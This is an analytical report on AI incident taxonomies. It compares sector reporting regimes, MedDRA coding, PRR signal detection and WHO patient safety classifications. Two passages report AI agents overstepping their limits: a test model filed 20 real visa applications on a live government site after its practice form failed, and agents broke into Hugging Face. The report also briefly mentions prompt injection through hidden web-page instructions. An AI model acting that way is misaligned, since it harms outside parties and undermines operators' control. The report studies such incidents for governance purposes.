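# Whether a single domain-agnostic taxonomy can serve AI incident reporting

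## What a shared incident taxonomy is and what it is for

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting reports of harm involving artificial intelligence. A domain-agnostic taxonomy is meant to apply unchanged in every sector that uses AI. Hospitals, carmakers and banks already report failures to their own regulators in their own terms, so a domain-agnostic taxonomy would have to replace those arrangements, supplement them or translate between them.

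To see the difficulty, suppose a company trains an image-recognition model mostly on sharp, well-lit pictures, and the model goes into three products: software that reads X-rays, an automated car, and a banking app that matches a customer's face to an identity card. The model gives wrong answers with high confidence on dim or blurred images. As a result, the X-ray software misses a tumour, the car hits a cyclist, and the banking app locks thousands of customers out of their accounts.

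In the United States, the maker of the X-ray software must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once it learns that the product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA receives over two million reports on medical devices a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The car falls under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, first issued in 2021. The order covers crashes that cause injury or certain property damage if an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the crash. A bank in the European Union must report IT incidents that seriously damage its critical functions, and must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major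 ICT-related incidents* (2026).

So the clinic's case is recorded as a device problem, the car's as a crash and the bank's as a service interruption. Each regulator could study its own file carefully and never learn that the same weakness had appeared in the other two cases.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as an automated car stopping inches from a pedestrian.

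People who accept all three sentences can still disagree about where near misses belong. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) set out the definitions that the OECD later built into its reporting framework. These definitions limit "incident" to harm that has happened and class near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news stories, counts "near harm" events as incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The car that stopped in time is therefore a hazard under the OECD definitions and an incident in the database.

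In October 2026 three US agencies added a definition that does not depend on harm to outsiders. Under it, a control incident occurs when an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own through software tools, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies this definition to a model that Anthropic was testing. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right, but it is hard to match the incident to any of the harms on the OECD's list.

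### Forms and categories

A shared scheme could provide a common record format or a common taxonomy, and discussions often confuse the two. A record format lists the fields that a report must or may contain, and a taxonomy supplies the categories that fill some of those fields.

The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose combines a record format with two short taxonomies. The record format has fields for when the incident began and ended (with a box to tick if the date is an estimate), the model's name and version, how people were using it, and who or what was harmed. Two fields contain the taxonomies. One lists harms, including physical, psychological and financial harm, discrimination, loss of privacy and "other". The second lists suspected contributing factors, including data, model, user behaviour, gaps in governance and "unknown". Two sectors could adopt every field in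 this template and still put completely different categories in those two lists.

The first list contains harm codes, which record what damage the event did and to whom, and the other contains cause codes, which record why it happened. When a scheme keeps such dimensions separate, each one is called a facet, and a coder can fill in one without settling the other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, is a fairly detailed harm facet, with 13 types of harm and five levels of severity for each, from negligible to catastrophic.

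Harm codes would separate the three failures of the image model. The clinic and road failures would be coded as physical harm, and the bank failure as financial loss if anyone lost money. Only a cause code could group all three, and only if someone had found the cause and the list had a category at the right level of detail. "Model issue" would be too broad, because it would also cover nearly everything else that can go wrong inside a model.

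### Five jobs for one scheme

People want at least five things from an incident taxonomy: to find similar events, to count them, to notice new problems, to explain causes, and to settle who has to report.

Of these uses, finding earlier cases requires the least precise labels. An investigator looking for cases like the one at hand needs labels to search by, but they can be loose and overlapping, because a misfiled record wastes only a few minutes of reading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires fields for the mechanism by which an AI agent failed, which general collections lack, so readers can search for failures by how they happened.

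The same records are much harder to use for counting. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a raw count mixes at least three quantities: people's readiness to report, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred (exposure), and the harm per unit of use. If use and the share of events reported both double, the count quadruples even though the systems are as safe as before. Better categories cannot separate these quantities. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so its crash totals cannot be used to compare companies' crash rates. The FDA warns that its device reports alone are not enough to work out how common a problem is.

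Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that these represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The estimate rose much more than the number of records because one record may describe a single person and another may summarise a company's figures for all its users. Bank reporting has the opposite problem, because many small European banks run on the same suppliers' systems. The European Supervisory Authorities say that one failure in those systems can generate dozens of reports.

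A fixed list of categories works worst for new kinds of failure. A failure that nobody foresaw has no code, so it goes into a residual category such as "other" or "unknown", along with unrelated incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI techniques and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under its "other" category. Maintainers could revise the list, but then they could no longer compare this year's figures with last year's. *The Agent Incident Registry* at least marks the records that its taxonomy does not cover, so someone can review them.

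Putting an incident in a category does not supply the evidence needed to explain its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public databases contain only what someone published or volunteered, whereas the companies that build and run the systems can collect comprehensive data on them. A cause code that a volunteer assigns from a newspaper story is closer to a guess than a finding. The same code is much more reliable when an engineer assigns it after reading the logs, but the two entries look identical in the database.

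A taxonomy also has a legal use, for which the boundaries of a category matter most. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A researcher looking for similar events would want the case in the collection regardless of the threshold. Categories can also determine who deals with an event. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, divide AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction, and plan separate guidance for each. Under that division, damage done by an agent following instructions that an outsider hid in a web page belongs with the attacks, while the same damage done unprompted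 belongs with the malfunctions, although the victim may not be able to tell the difference.

One scheme is unlikely to serve all of these purposes well. Counting incidents over many years requires stable categories, but the categories have to change if they are to help people notice new problems. A legal duty to report needs a threshold that a company's lawyer can apply within hours, when the cause is usually still unknown. Whether a shared taxonomy works therefore depends on what it is used for.

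### Three claims

It also has no answer until someone says which part is to be shared. The proposal for a single scheme contains three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail:

1. One record format can serve all sectors.
2. One set of harm codes can serve all sectors.
3. One set of cause codes can serve all sectors.

The record format looks like the easiest to share, since nearly every report needs a date, a system and an account of what happened. A field that one sector needs and another cannot fill would count against sharing it. Crash reports to NHTSA, for example, record the condition of the road surface, which would not apply to a bank's report. The usual remedy is a small core of fields for everyone, with extensions for what only one sector needs. The smaller the core, the weaker the case for a single format. If nearly everything useful ends up in the extensions, the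 sectors share little more than basic details such as the date and the system.

Harm codes should also work fairly well across sectors, since a death can be coded the same way in a hospital or on a road. Problems are more likely with severity and with harms that only some sectors have reason to look for.

Cause codes are the part of a shared taxonomy that may not work across sectors. The people who best understand why something failed tend to describe it in their own field's terms, and a list general enough for everyone may be too vague to help any of them decide what to fix. If sectors keep their own cause codes, someone has to write a crosswalk, a table that translates the categories of one scheme into those of another. A crosswalk loses detail wherever several categories in one scheme correspond to a single category in the other.

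### Which disagreements have to be settled

Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions of an incident must eventually be reconciled because they fix legal duties, but that different taxonomies can coexist. If only one of two jurisdictions includes near misses in its definition, a company would have to report the same near miss in one and not the other. Taxonomies can describe different aspects of an incident, so a record can carry one label for the harm and another for the cause without contradiction. The AI Incident Database has supported several taxonomies from early on because, as McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reasonable people will have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently.

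Definitions and taxonomies are harder to separate than this otherwise persuasive argument assumes. Once a law ties a deadline to a type of harm, as the EU's AI Act does, a harm code determines legal duties just as a definition does. The argument also covers only taxonomies that answer different questions. Separate lists of causes for hospitals and banks answer the same question in two places, and having two reasonable lists doesn't help somebody find out whether the image model's weakness is spreading. Sidhu and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy. Their case for coexistence therefore supports keeping harm and cause separate, but leaves open whether each sector can use its own list of causes.

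They also leave open the harder problem of whether the categories can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every incident fits exactly one, without becoming too coarse to be informative. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive. Making categories exclusive is harder, because real events have several causes and do several kinds of harm. The template of Sidhu and colleagues doesn't try to, and lets reporters tick all the boxes that apply. The MIT AI Incident Tracker also allows overlap, so the same incident can be counted under more than one type of harm. The more sectors a list has to cover, the more tempting it is to merge categories until everything fits.

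### Measuring whether coders agree

Categories are of little use if two people reading the same report choose different ones. Coder agreement is how often people who independently classify the same report pick the same category. The raw percentage overstates how reliable the taxonomy is, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this.

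Say two coders sort 100 reports into "design fault" and "user error", and each of them uses each label half the time. They agree on 80 reports. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 50. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would give,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

The coders' kappa is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that they always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

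The correction matters most when nearly all reports fall into one category. If both coders put 90 of the 100 reports under "user error", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 matching labels give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Coders using a coarse scheme can therefore agree on a high percentage of reports while barely distinguishing between them. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreements. It can handle any number of coders, missing judgements, and ordered scales on which confusing "negligible" with "catastrophic" counts as worse than confusing two neighbouring levels.

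Software now does some of this coding. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade each incident, and its makers say the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is more reassuring the better the two experts agree. But none of these measures of agreement shows that a label is correct. If the only source is a news story in which the company blames the driver, two careful coders will both choose "user error" and get a perfect agreement score, whether or not the driver was at fault.

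## MedDRA: one vocabulary for drug side effects

Drug regulators have had a shared vocabulary for harm, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), since 1999. Companies and health authorities use its medical terms to record adverse events, which are anything bad that happens to a patient during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. MedDRA has to serve cancer drugs, vaccines and sleeping pills, so it is a good test of whether one set of harm codes can cover a very wide field.

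Before MedDRA, companies chose among several dictionaries, including the World Health Organization's WHO-ART and the FDA's COSTART. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) reports that companies often customised a dictionary for a single trial. In 1994 regulators and the industry turned to a common dictionary, at first so that companies could submit data electronically in a standard form.

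The choice of dictionary could change what a trial seemed to show. Schroll and colleagues describe a 1997 comparison in which researchers coded the adverse events from one trial in both MedDRA and COSTART. They found an exact or acceptable match for 90% of the events in MedDRA but only 62% in COSTART. They used 267 different codes from MedDRA and 169 from COSTART, and the two lists of the ten most common adverse events differed substantially.

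The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, owns MedDRA. A separate body, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), maintains it day to day. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) describe this arrangement in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. All three work for the MSSO, so they are well informed but not neutral.

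### From "queasy" to an organ class

When a patient in a trial complains of feeling queasy, a coder looks for the closest of MedDRA's lowest level terms, many of which are synonyms or alternative spellings. Each lowest level term belongs to a preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept. Above that are three levels of progressively broader groups. The table shows all five levels for "queasy", an example from a page in Oracle's software manual, *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*

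| Level | Entry for "queasy" | Entries at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Queasy | 81,812 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 24,289 |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,737 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |

The number of organ classes comes from O'Hare and colleagues, and the other counts come from *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2022). The dictionary keeps growing. CIOMS (2025), an international council of medical science organisations, counts more than 25,000 preferred terms in version 24.1 (September 2021). The MSSO releases a new version every 1 March and 1 September. Users can't add terms themselves but can request changes, which the MSSO's medical officers review. For version 29.0 (March 2026), the MSSO processed 1,380 requests and approved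 1,042, according to RegIntelHub (2026), a newsletter on drug regulation.

A preferred term can belong to several organ classes, but only one is its primary class, so that summary tables count each event once. The MSSO sets the primary class for all users, and its choice doesn't suit every purpose. Schroll and colleagues cite researchers on an HIV trial who reassigned events to the classes that best fitted their study, which changed 23% of the primary classes. Some assignments also separate terms that belong together. "Hepatic function abnormal" is under disorders of the liver and bile ducts, but "liver function test abnormal" is under "Investigations", the class for test results.

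### How shared codes make signals visible

Databases of suspected side effects, like collections of AI incidents, lack figures for exposure, which here means how many people took each drug. Regulators partly make up for this by comparing the share of reports that mention a given side effect. If bleeding ulcers make up a much larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs, the difference should be investigated. This comparison only works if reports on all the drugs use the same codes for side effects.

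The simplest measure of this kind is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Let $a$ be the number of reports on the drug that mention the event and $b$ the number that don't, and let $c$ and $d$ be the same two numbers for all other drugs. Then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

A PRR of 1 means that the event is as common among the drug's reports as among everyone else's.

A hypothetical painkiller has 200 reports in a database with 10,000 reports on other drugs. Six of the 200 mention a bleeding ulcer, and coders have split them among three fine terms, with two each under bleeding stomach ulcers, bleeding duodenal ulcers, and a general term for bleeding ulcers. Analysts usually require a minimum number of reports as well as a high ratio, because one or two reports could easily be a coincidence. If the minimum is three, all three terms fall short and nobody looks at the painkiller.

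Grouping the terms gives six reports, which is enough. If 20 of the 10,000 other reports also mention a bleeding ulcer, then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{6/200}{20/10{,}000} = \frac{0.03}{0.002} = 15$$

Now suppose the analyst groups more broadly and adds nausea, which is in the same organ class. Ten of the painkiller's reports mention nausea, as do 600 of the others, and no report mentions both problems. The ratio becomes

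$$\text{PRR} = \frac{16/200}{620/10{,}000} = \frac{0.08}{0.062} \approx 1.3$$

Nausea is so common that merging it with the ulcers hides the ulcer signal. The merged group's ratio of 1.3 is still above 1, but analysts often look at the lower end of the confidence interval instead, to allow for chance. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 6 for the ulcers alone and about 0.8 for the merged group, so a rule that requires it to be above 1 would flag the ulcers but miss the merged group.

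A high ratio doesn't show that the drug caused anything. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), it is used to decide whether to examine the individual reports more closely. DCVMN (2026), a network of vaccine manufacturers, gives an example of a weekly routine in which staff remove duplicate reports, map the rest to standard codes, calculate the ratios and rank the results. Clinicians then review the results at the top.

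The PRR is also only a partial substitute for exposure data. If publicity about a drug doubles reports of every kind, the shares stay the same and so does the ratio. But if the publicity concerns only ulcers, the ratio for ulcers rises even though the drug is no more dangerous.

### How fine should the categories be?

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, compared levels of MedDRA using reports the FDA received from 2001 to 2005 on 26 drugs. They ran three statistical methods, including the PRR, on preferred terms, high level terms and Standardised MedDRA Queries. Each query is a ready-made list of preferred terms related to one medical condition, and the terms can come from different organ classes.

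They then checked the flags against a reference database of documented side effects. They were most interested in side effects that were missing from the drug's US label at approval but had some published evidence behind them, since screening might have caught these early. With all three methods, such side effects made up the smallest share of flags for preferred terms, a larger share for high level terms and the largest for the queries. But a flag for a group of terms is medically vaguer, so an analyst has to examine the terms inside it.

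This is decent but inconclusive evidence for grouping. A method can improve its share of useful flags by raising fewer flags, without finding more side effects. A wide group is also more likely to contain something that somebody has already documented.

The European Medicines Agency prefers finer categories. It considers preferred terms good for both catching real side effects and avoiding false alarms, citing a two-page 2012 report by Hill and colleagues on grouping related terms. It also says that none of MedDRA's formal groupings has proved better for detecting signals. The choice of statistic seems to matter less. *PROTECT* (2016), the agency's summary of a five-year European research project, reports that many measures worked equally well and that performance depended on the threshold for raising a flag.

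These positions are closer than they look, because the European Medicines Agency allows analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms. Its test is whether someone reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, could reasonably be unsure which of two terms to use. The three ulcer terms would probably pass this test, but ulcers and nausea clearly would not. This seems a better way to decide which terms to combine than grouping everything at one level of the hierarchy.

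MedDRA's middle levels don't always group similar symptoms together. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* gives the example of abdominal pain. The obvious high level term also includes pain in the oesophagus but leaves out abdominal discomfort, which is in a different group with hiccups. Merging the two groups would add abdominal discomfort, but also hiccups.

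The FDA has responded by building 104 of its own groupings of MedDRA terms, according to RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals. One reason was insomnia, which coders can record under several preferred terms, so a company's tables may understate how many patients slept badly. A signal can disappear this way because everyone has picked the most precise term available. The FDA's Unger told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that people sometimes call this "divide and hide", though Unger didn't mainly blame deliberate effort by companies.

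### How often coders get it wrong

None of these methods helps if coders choose the wrong term, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Schroll and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies of coding in clinical trials. Of the 520 studies their search returned, they included 12, and only one of those had measured whether two coders agreed.

In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events. They chose different preferred terms for 12% of the events but differed on only about 5% at a higher level of the hierarchy, so many of the disagreements were between related terms. A medical committee also judged 8% of the codes inaccurate, in cases the coders had thought easy. With thousands of terms to choose from, two people would rarely agree by chance, so 88% agreement is a much better result here than it would be with two categories.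 However, this was a single small study of an early version of MedDRA.

Revising the dictionary can also change how existing terms are classified. The same researchers checked 436 lowest level terms after an update and found that 38, or 9%, now belonged to a different preferred term, a different organ class or both. Older data would need recoding before anyone could compare them with new figures.

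The most worrying errors concern suicide. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the company's tables showed an excess of "emotional lability". The FDA and independent experts later found that all the patients coded this way had suicidal tendencies, and that other suicidal patients had been coded as "aggression" or "exacerbation of depression". Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was probably deliberate.

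Careful coding can have a similar effect. The MedDRA coding manual instructed coders to record an intentional overdose as an overdose, and a cut wrist as a self-inflicted laceration, unless the report stated that the patient meant to die. The rule sensibly stops coders from guessing at motives, but it makes suicide attempts harder to find. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* describes a reanalysis of nine trials of another antidepressant, duloxetine, in which the written accounts and the codes suggested different numbers of suicide-related events. The researchers found the written accounts more informative. This is a strong argument for keeping the original description next to the code in any incident database, because later readers can use it to recode the incident and can't recover it from the code.

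### What carries over to AI incidents

MedDRA covers a wide range of drugs and diseases, but nearly all of its terms describe effects on the human body. Liver damage is the same kind of harm whichever drug causes it, and MedDRA's organ classes are based on anatomy that all patients share. AI incidents can also damage finances, reputations and legal rights, which have no comparable shared structure. MedDRA would be a good model for classifying physical injuries caused by AI, but it is much weaker evidence that one list can also cover the other harms.

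MedDRA does not cover all of medicine. It excludes animal toxicology, and regulators of veterinary medicines use a separate dictionary, VeDDRA. The European Medicines Agency's *Combined VeDDRA list of clinical terms for reporting suspected adverse events* (2026) marks each lowest level term as animal, human or common to both. This structure is close to the common core with extensions that some people want for AI. MedDRA includes some terms for malfunctioning medical devices, but device regulators have their own codes for faults.

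The other big difference is that MedDRA leaves causation to separate assessment. The code "Nausea" records that a patient felt sick, and reviewers have to work out whether the drug was responsible. MedDRA's record therefore supports the claim that a wide field can share codes for harms, but provides almost no evidence about codes for causes. The WHO's patient safety scheme is a closer test of shared cause codes because it also classifies contributing factors.

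Drug safety analysts can still do much of their work without cause codes because every report names the suspected drug. Screening depends as much on standard product names as on standard event names. Reports on the faulty image model would name three different products, so they would also need a field for the underlying model. That field belongs in the record format rather than in a list of causes. Even then, the model would stand out only if the reports shared a code for what the system did, such as giving a confident wrong answer.

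Sharing codes also doesn't require pooling all the data in one analysis. The European Medicines Agency reports that in large international databases, comparing reports within subgroups, such as age groups or regions, finds more real side effects and raises fewer false alarms than analyzing all reports together. An AI database could similarly compare medical systems with other medical systems, using codes that every sector shares. But the agency warns in the same guidance that the benefit may not appear in small databases, and a new AI incident database split by sector could have too few reports in each sector.

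A defender of a single AI taxonomy could at least cite MedDRA against the objection that nobody could keep such a large vocabulary up to date. The MSSO has kept MedDRA current for more than 25 years, with translations into 23 languages. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, but the MSSO issued 68 in a special release on 19 April and explained them in two webinars that reached more than 1,100 people. O'Hare and colleagues acknowledge that some national authorities were slow to adopt the new terms.

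Translating between vocabularies also takes continuing work. In a partly EU-funded project, the MSSO and the owner of SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, worked with partners to build crosswalks between MedDRA and SNOMED CT in both directions. SNOMED International's *2026 SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package PRODUCTION release available* (2026) ties the latest release to a particular edition of SNOMED CT. Crosswalks from coarse to fine categories are especially awkward. One researcher's search for MedDRA equivalents of 315 WHO-ART terms produced 943 preferred terms, so a coder converting an old record would often have to return to the original text to choose among them.

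This reply seems right, as long as someone pays. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers use MedDRA for free, while companies pay a subscription that rises with their turnover. Companies have little choice but to subscribe, because the EU and Japan require MedDRA codes in applications for drug approval. An AI taxonomy that nobody was obliged to use would need another source of funding.

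## The WHO patient safety classification and computer-related incidents

MedDRA gives analysts codes for what happened to a patient but leaves them to determine the cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to classify both, for every kind of harm patients suffer during care, from falls and infections to transfusions of the wrong blood. An international panel began work soon after 2005 and consulted experts in safety, systems engineering, health policy, medicine and law. According to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the task was long and complex and didn't produce a complete classification.

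In 2009, WHO published *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (ICPS), a model of the information that describes an incident. In introducing it, WHO notes that the framework "is not a classification".

### Ten classes for any kind of harm

The framework sorts that information into ten classes. The table fills them in for the X-ray software that missed a tumour, with invented details.

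| Class | Entry for the missed tumour |
|---|---|
| Incident type | Clinical process, or medical device |
| Patient outcomes | Cancer diagnosis four months late |
| Patient characteristics | Woman, 61, persistent cough |
| Incident characteristics | Outpatient clinic, evening session |
| Contributing factors/hazards | Blurred image, overconfident software, hurried doctor |
| Organizational outcomes | Complaint, extra scans |
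| Detection | Second doctor reread the image |
| Mitigating factors | Follow-up scan already in the diary |
| Ameliorating actions | Earlier treatment slot, apology |
| Actions taken to reduce risk | Clinic now rejects blurred images |

The classes are facets that can be used in a wide range of settings. *Examining markers of safety in homecare* applies them to patients looked after at home and lists being home alone as a contributing factor.

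The WHO classification has no incident type specifically for software faults. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a review of 36 studies, lists the types as clinical process, documentation, infection, medication, blood, nutrition, oxygen, medical device, behaviour, patient accidents, infrastructure and resources. Without misusing the classification, one hospital could file a software fault under "clinical process" and another could file the same fault under "medical device".

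The software could still appear as a contributing factor, which WHO defines as something *thought* to have played a part in an incident. The word "thought" is realistic. Liam Donaldson, WHO's patient safety envoy, writes in the foreword to the 2020 document that causes are too often "a matter of local opinion", because the core data in many systems are a staff member's first report. In the example, the doctor on duty would know that she was in a hurry, but probably not that the software had been trained mostly on sharp pictures.

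### From ten classes to a short form

WHO says the framework didn't spread further because many reporting systems already existed, it was built for wider purposes than incident reports, and few people know about it. Those who used it often found it an excellent starting point for designing a system. It also shaped ICD-11, the current edition of WHO's classification of diseases, which has codes for patient safety events.

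In 2011 WHO started work on a much smaller scheme, a record format called the Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety. WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide* explains that many countries had no national reporting, and that those that did struggled to get practical information out of the mass of data. The basic version of the model has a free-text account and eight categories: the patient's age and sex, the time, the place, the agents involved, the type of incident, the outcome, the resulting action and the reporter's role. The advanced version has ten categories because it replaces "agents involved" with separate entries for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors, so the basic version is shorter mainly because it compresses the part about causes.

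Researchers first compared the model with incident reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan. The broad categories were more consistent than the detailed content, which varied greatly with the purpose of the reports and the resources available. In 2015 the EU and WHO reviewed 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries, and seven of the countries complied fully with the model. A third evaluation covered Africa, Asia and the Western Pacific, but only four countries took part. All four complied with the basic version of the model. Resistance to change was the greatest obstacle to introducing it.

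This is fairly good evidence that countries can share a record format, but the test was easy to pass, because a form can comply by having fields for details such as time and location, which most incident forms would have anyway. Two countries can both comply and still sort incidents into different types. The European review also found that the reporting systems were of very limited use for learning. WHO concluded in 2020 that the data categories needed further work, "especially those dealing with causation".

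### Finding 99 incidents among 42,616

Around the time WHO published its framework, Magrabi and colleagues searched a general collection of 42,616 incidents for computer problems. The incidents came from a voluntary reporting database covering one Australian state from 2003 to 2005. The search found 123 incidents, and 99 (0.2% of the collection) remained after they removed duplicates and unrelated cases.

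The team drew natural categories from a quarter of the incidents, and two coders then independently classified the rest. This produced a list of 32 types of problem. Of the 117 problems they found, about 31% involved putting information into the computer, 20% transferring it, and 20% getting it out. Another 24% were general technical faults.

The researchers also separated machine faults (55%) from problems in how people and computers interacted (45%). Machine faults mostly delayed clinical work, while interaction problems mostly meant that staff had to redo something. A hospital that wanted to reduce delays would therefore have to fix different things from one that wanted to reduce rework, and a single "computer problem" category wouldn't help either one decide what to fix.

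The figure of 0.2% is a poor guide to how often computers were involved because it counts only cases in which the reporter noticed the computer's part and mentioned it. The reports also predate the WHO's ICPS, so they show how a general collection handled a new technology rather than how well the ICPS would have handled it.

Magrabi's list itself soon needed four more types: software functionality, system configuration, interfaces with devices, and network configuration. The team added them in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*, after trying the list on reports to the FDA. In these reports, 96% of the problems were machine faults and 4% concerned interaction with people.

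The difference between the American and Australian reports is more likely to come from what the reporters could see than from worse American software or American nurses who were better with computers. Many reports to the FDA come from manufacturers, who can look inside the product, whereas the Australian reports came from health professionals, who mostly see the screen. If this explanation is right, the same cause codes can produce very different results depending on who fills in the form. That makes the reporter's role, one of the eight categories in WHO's basic model, more useful than it looks.

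Researchers and officials in other countries went on using the list or building their own:

- In the Netherlands, *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013) drew on 4,161 medication incidents from pharmacies and hospitals. The researchers used Magrabi's list and added terms where it had none.
- In Australia, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2020) offered Magrabi's list to hospitals that were introducing electronic systems for managing medicines. It wanted a standard because so many competing classifications were available.
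- In Finland, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, started from an earlier Finnish scheme and built a new one for mature record systems. They found that the types of error change as such systems develop.

The Finnish coders agreed on 97.7% of their choices in a blinded review, which is impressive but not corrected for chance. The researchers had also already rejected 74 of their 501 reports for containing too little information, so the agreement figure excludes the vaguest reports.

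### Adding a question about computers

A general scheme can be updated. A US federal health agency publishes the Common Formats, voluntary standard forms for reporting patient safety events. In 2010 the agency added a question about whether health information technology was implicated. Mardon, Olinger and colleagues (2014), in *Health Information Technology Adverse Event Reporting*, checked how well this worked in two large databases.

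In one of them, only 4% of reports had any answer to the questions about technology. In the other, about half did, and the researchers compared a sample of the answers with the written accounts. Their results imply roughly the following for every 1,000 answers. Reporters flagged 50 events as involving technology, and 69% of those, about 34, really did. Of the 950 events they didn't flag, 1.2%, or about 11, involved technology too. The share that the question missed was therefore

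$$\frac{11}{34 + 11} \approx 24\%$$

So about a quarter of the real cases were missed, and nearly a third of the flagged ones were mistakes. This is tolerable for finding similar cases, and much better than searching free text for the word "computer", but it would be unreliable for counting them.

The question was less useful for explaining what had gone wrong. More than half of the flagged events had "other" as their event type. The most common contributing factors were communication among staff, at about 40%, and staff inattention, at about a third. The researchers found many problems in the written accounts with the links between software systems, such as between the doctors' test-ordering system and the laboratory's own system, whereas a manager with only the codes would have seen mostly lapses by staff.

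Some of this resulted from how organisations used the forms. Hospitals often customised them, and many converted data from older taxonomies instead of collecting new data. Mardon and colleagues describe these conversions, or crosswalks, as complex, costly, different for each provider and limited in what they can achieve.

### England replaces its reporting system

England went further and replaced its whole system, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which had ageing infrastructure. Hospitals moved to a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), between 2021 and 2024.

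The new service asks which "agents" were involved in an incident, such as medications, devices, or IT systems and software, then asks more specialised questions based on the answer. The NRLS instead tried to give every incident a fine-grained type. The new design is close to a common core with extensions. According to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026), reporters answered the question about agents for 804,066 incidents in those three months. Most chose "none of the above", as the service's designers expected. IT systems or software was among the three most common other answers.

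A general patient safety scheme can thus now record the involvement of technology, but "IT systems or software" is a very broad label. It could cover both an AI scribe that invents a dose and a frozen login screen, and readers could tell them apart only from the follow-up questions or the written account. The number of records may also be a poor measure of a problem's scale. In NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy*, the national director of patient safety, Aidan Fowler, mentions several recent incidents involving algorithms that could have affected the care of thousands of patients.

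Revising a scheme also has drawbacks. In early 2026, NHS trusts and primary care recorded only 18% of their incidents using the latest version of the taxonomy. To compare these with incidents recorded using the previous version, NHS England had to merge categories, such as inpatient and community maternity services.

The change of system affected even the harm codes. Both systems use the same five levels of physical harm, though the new one defines them more clearly. Yet NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) shows that the monthly average of fatal incidents rose from 558 to 1,273 and that moderate harm rose by 89%, while incidents without harm rose by only 3%. NHS England thinks a real increase is unlikely. Its possible explanations include less accurate coding by people new to the system, a different mix of organisations, and the loss of a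 check on harm levels before the data became available.

### Out of date, or too general?

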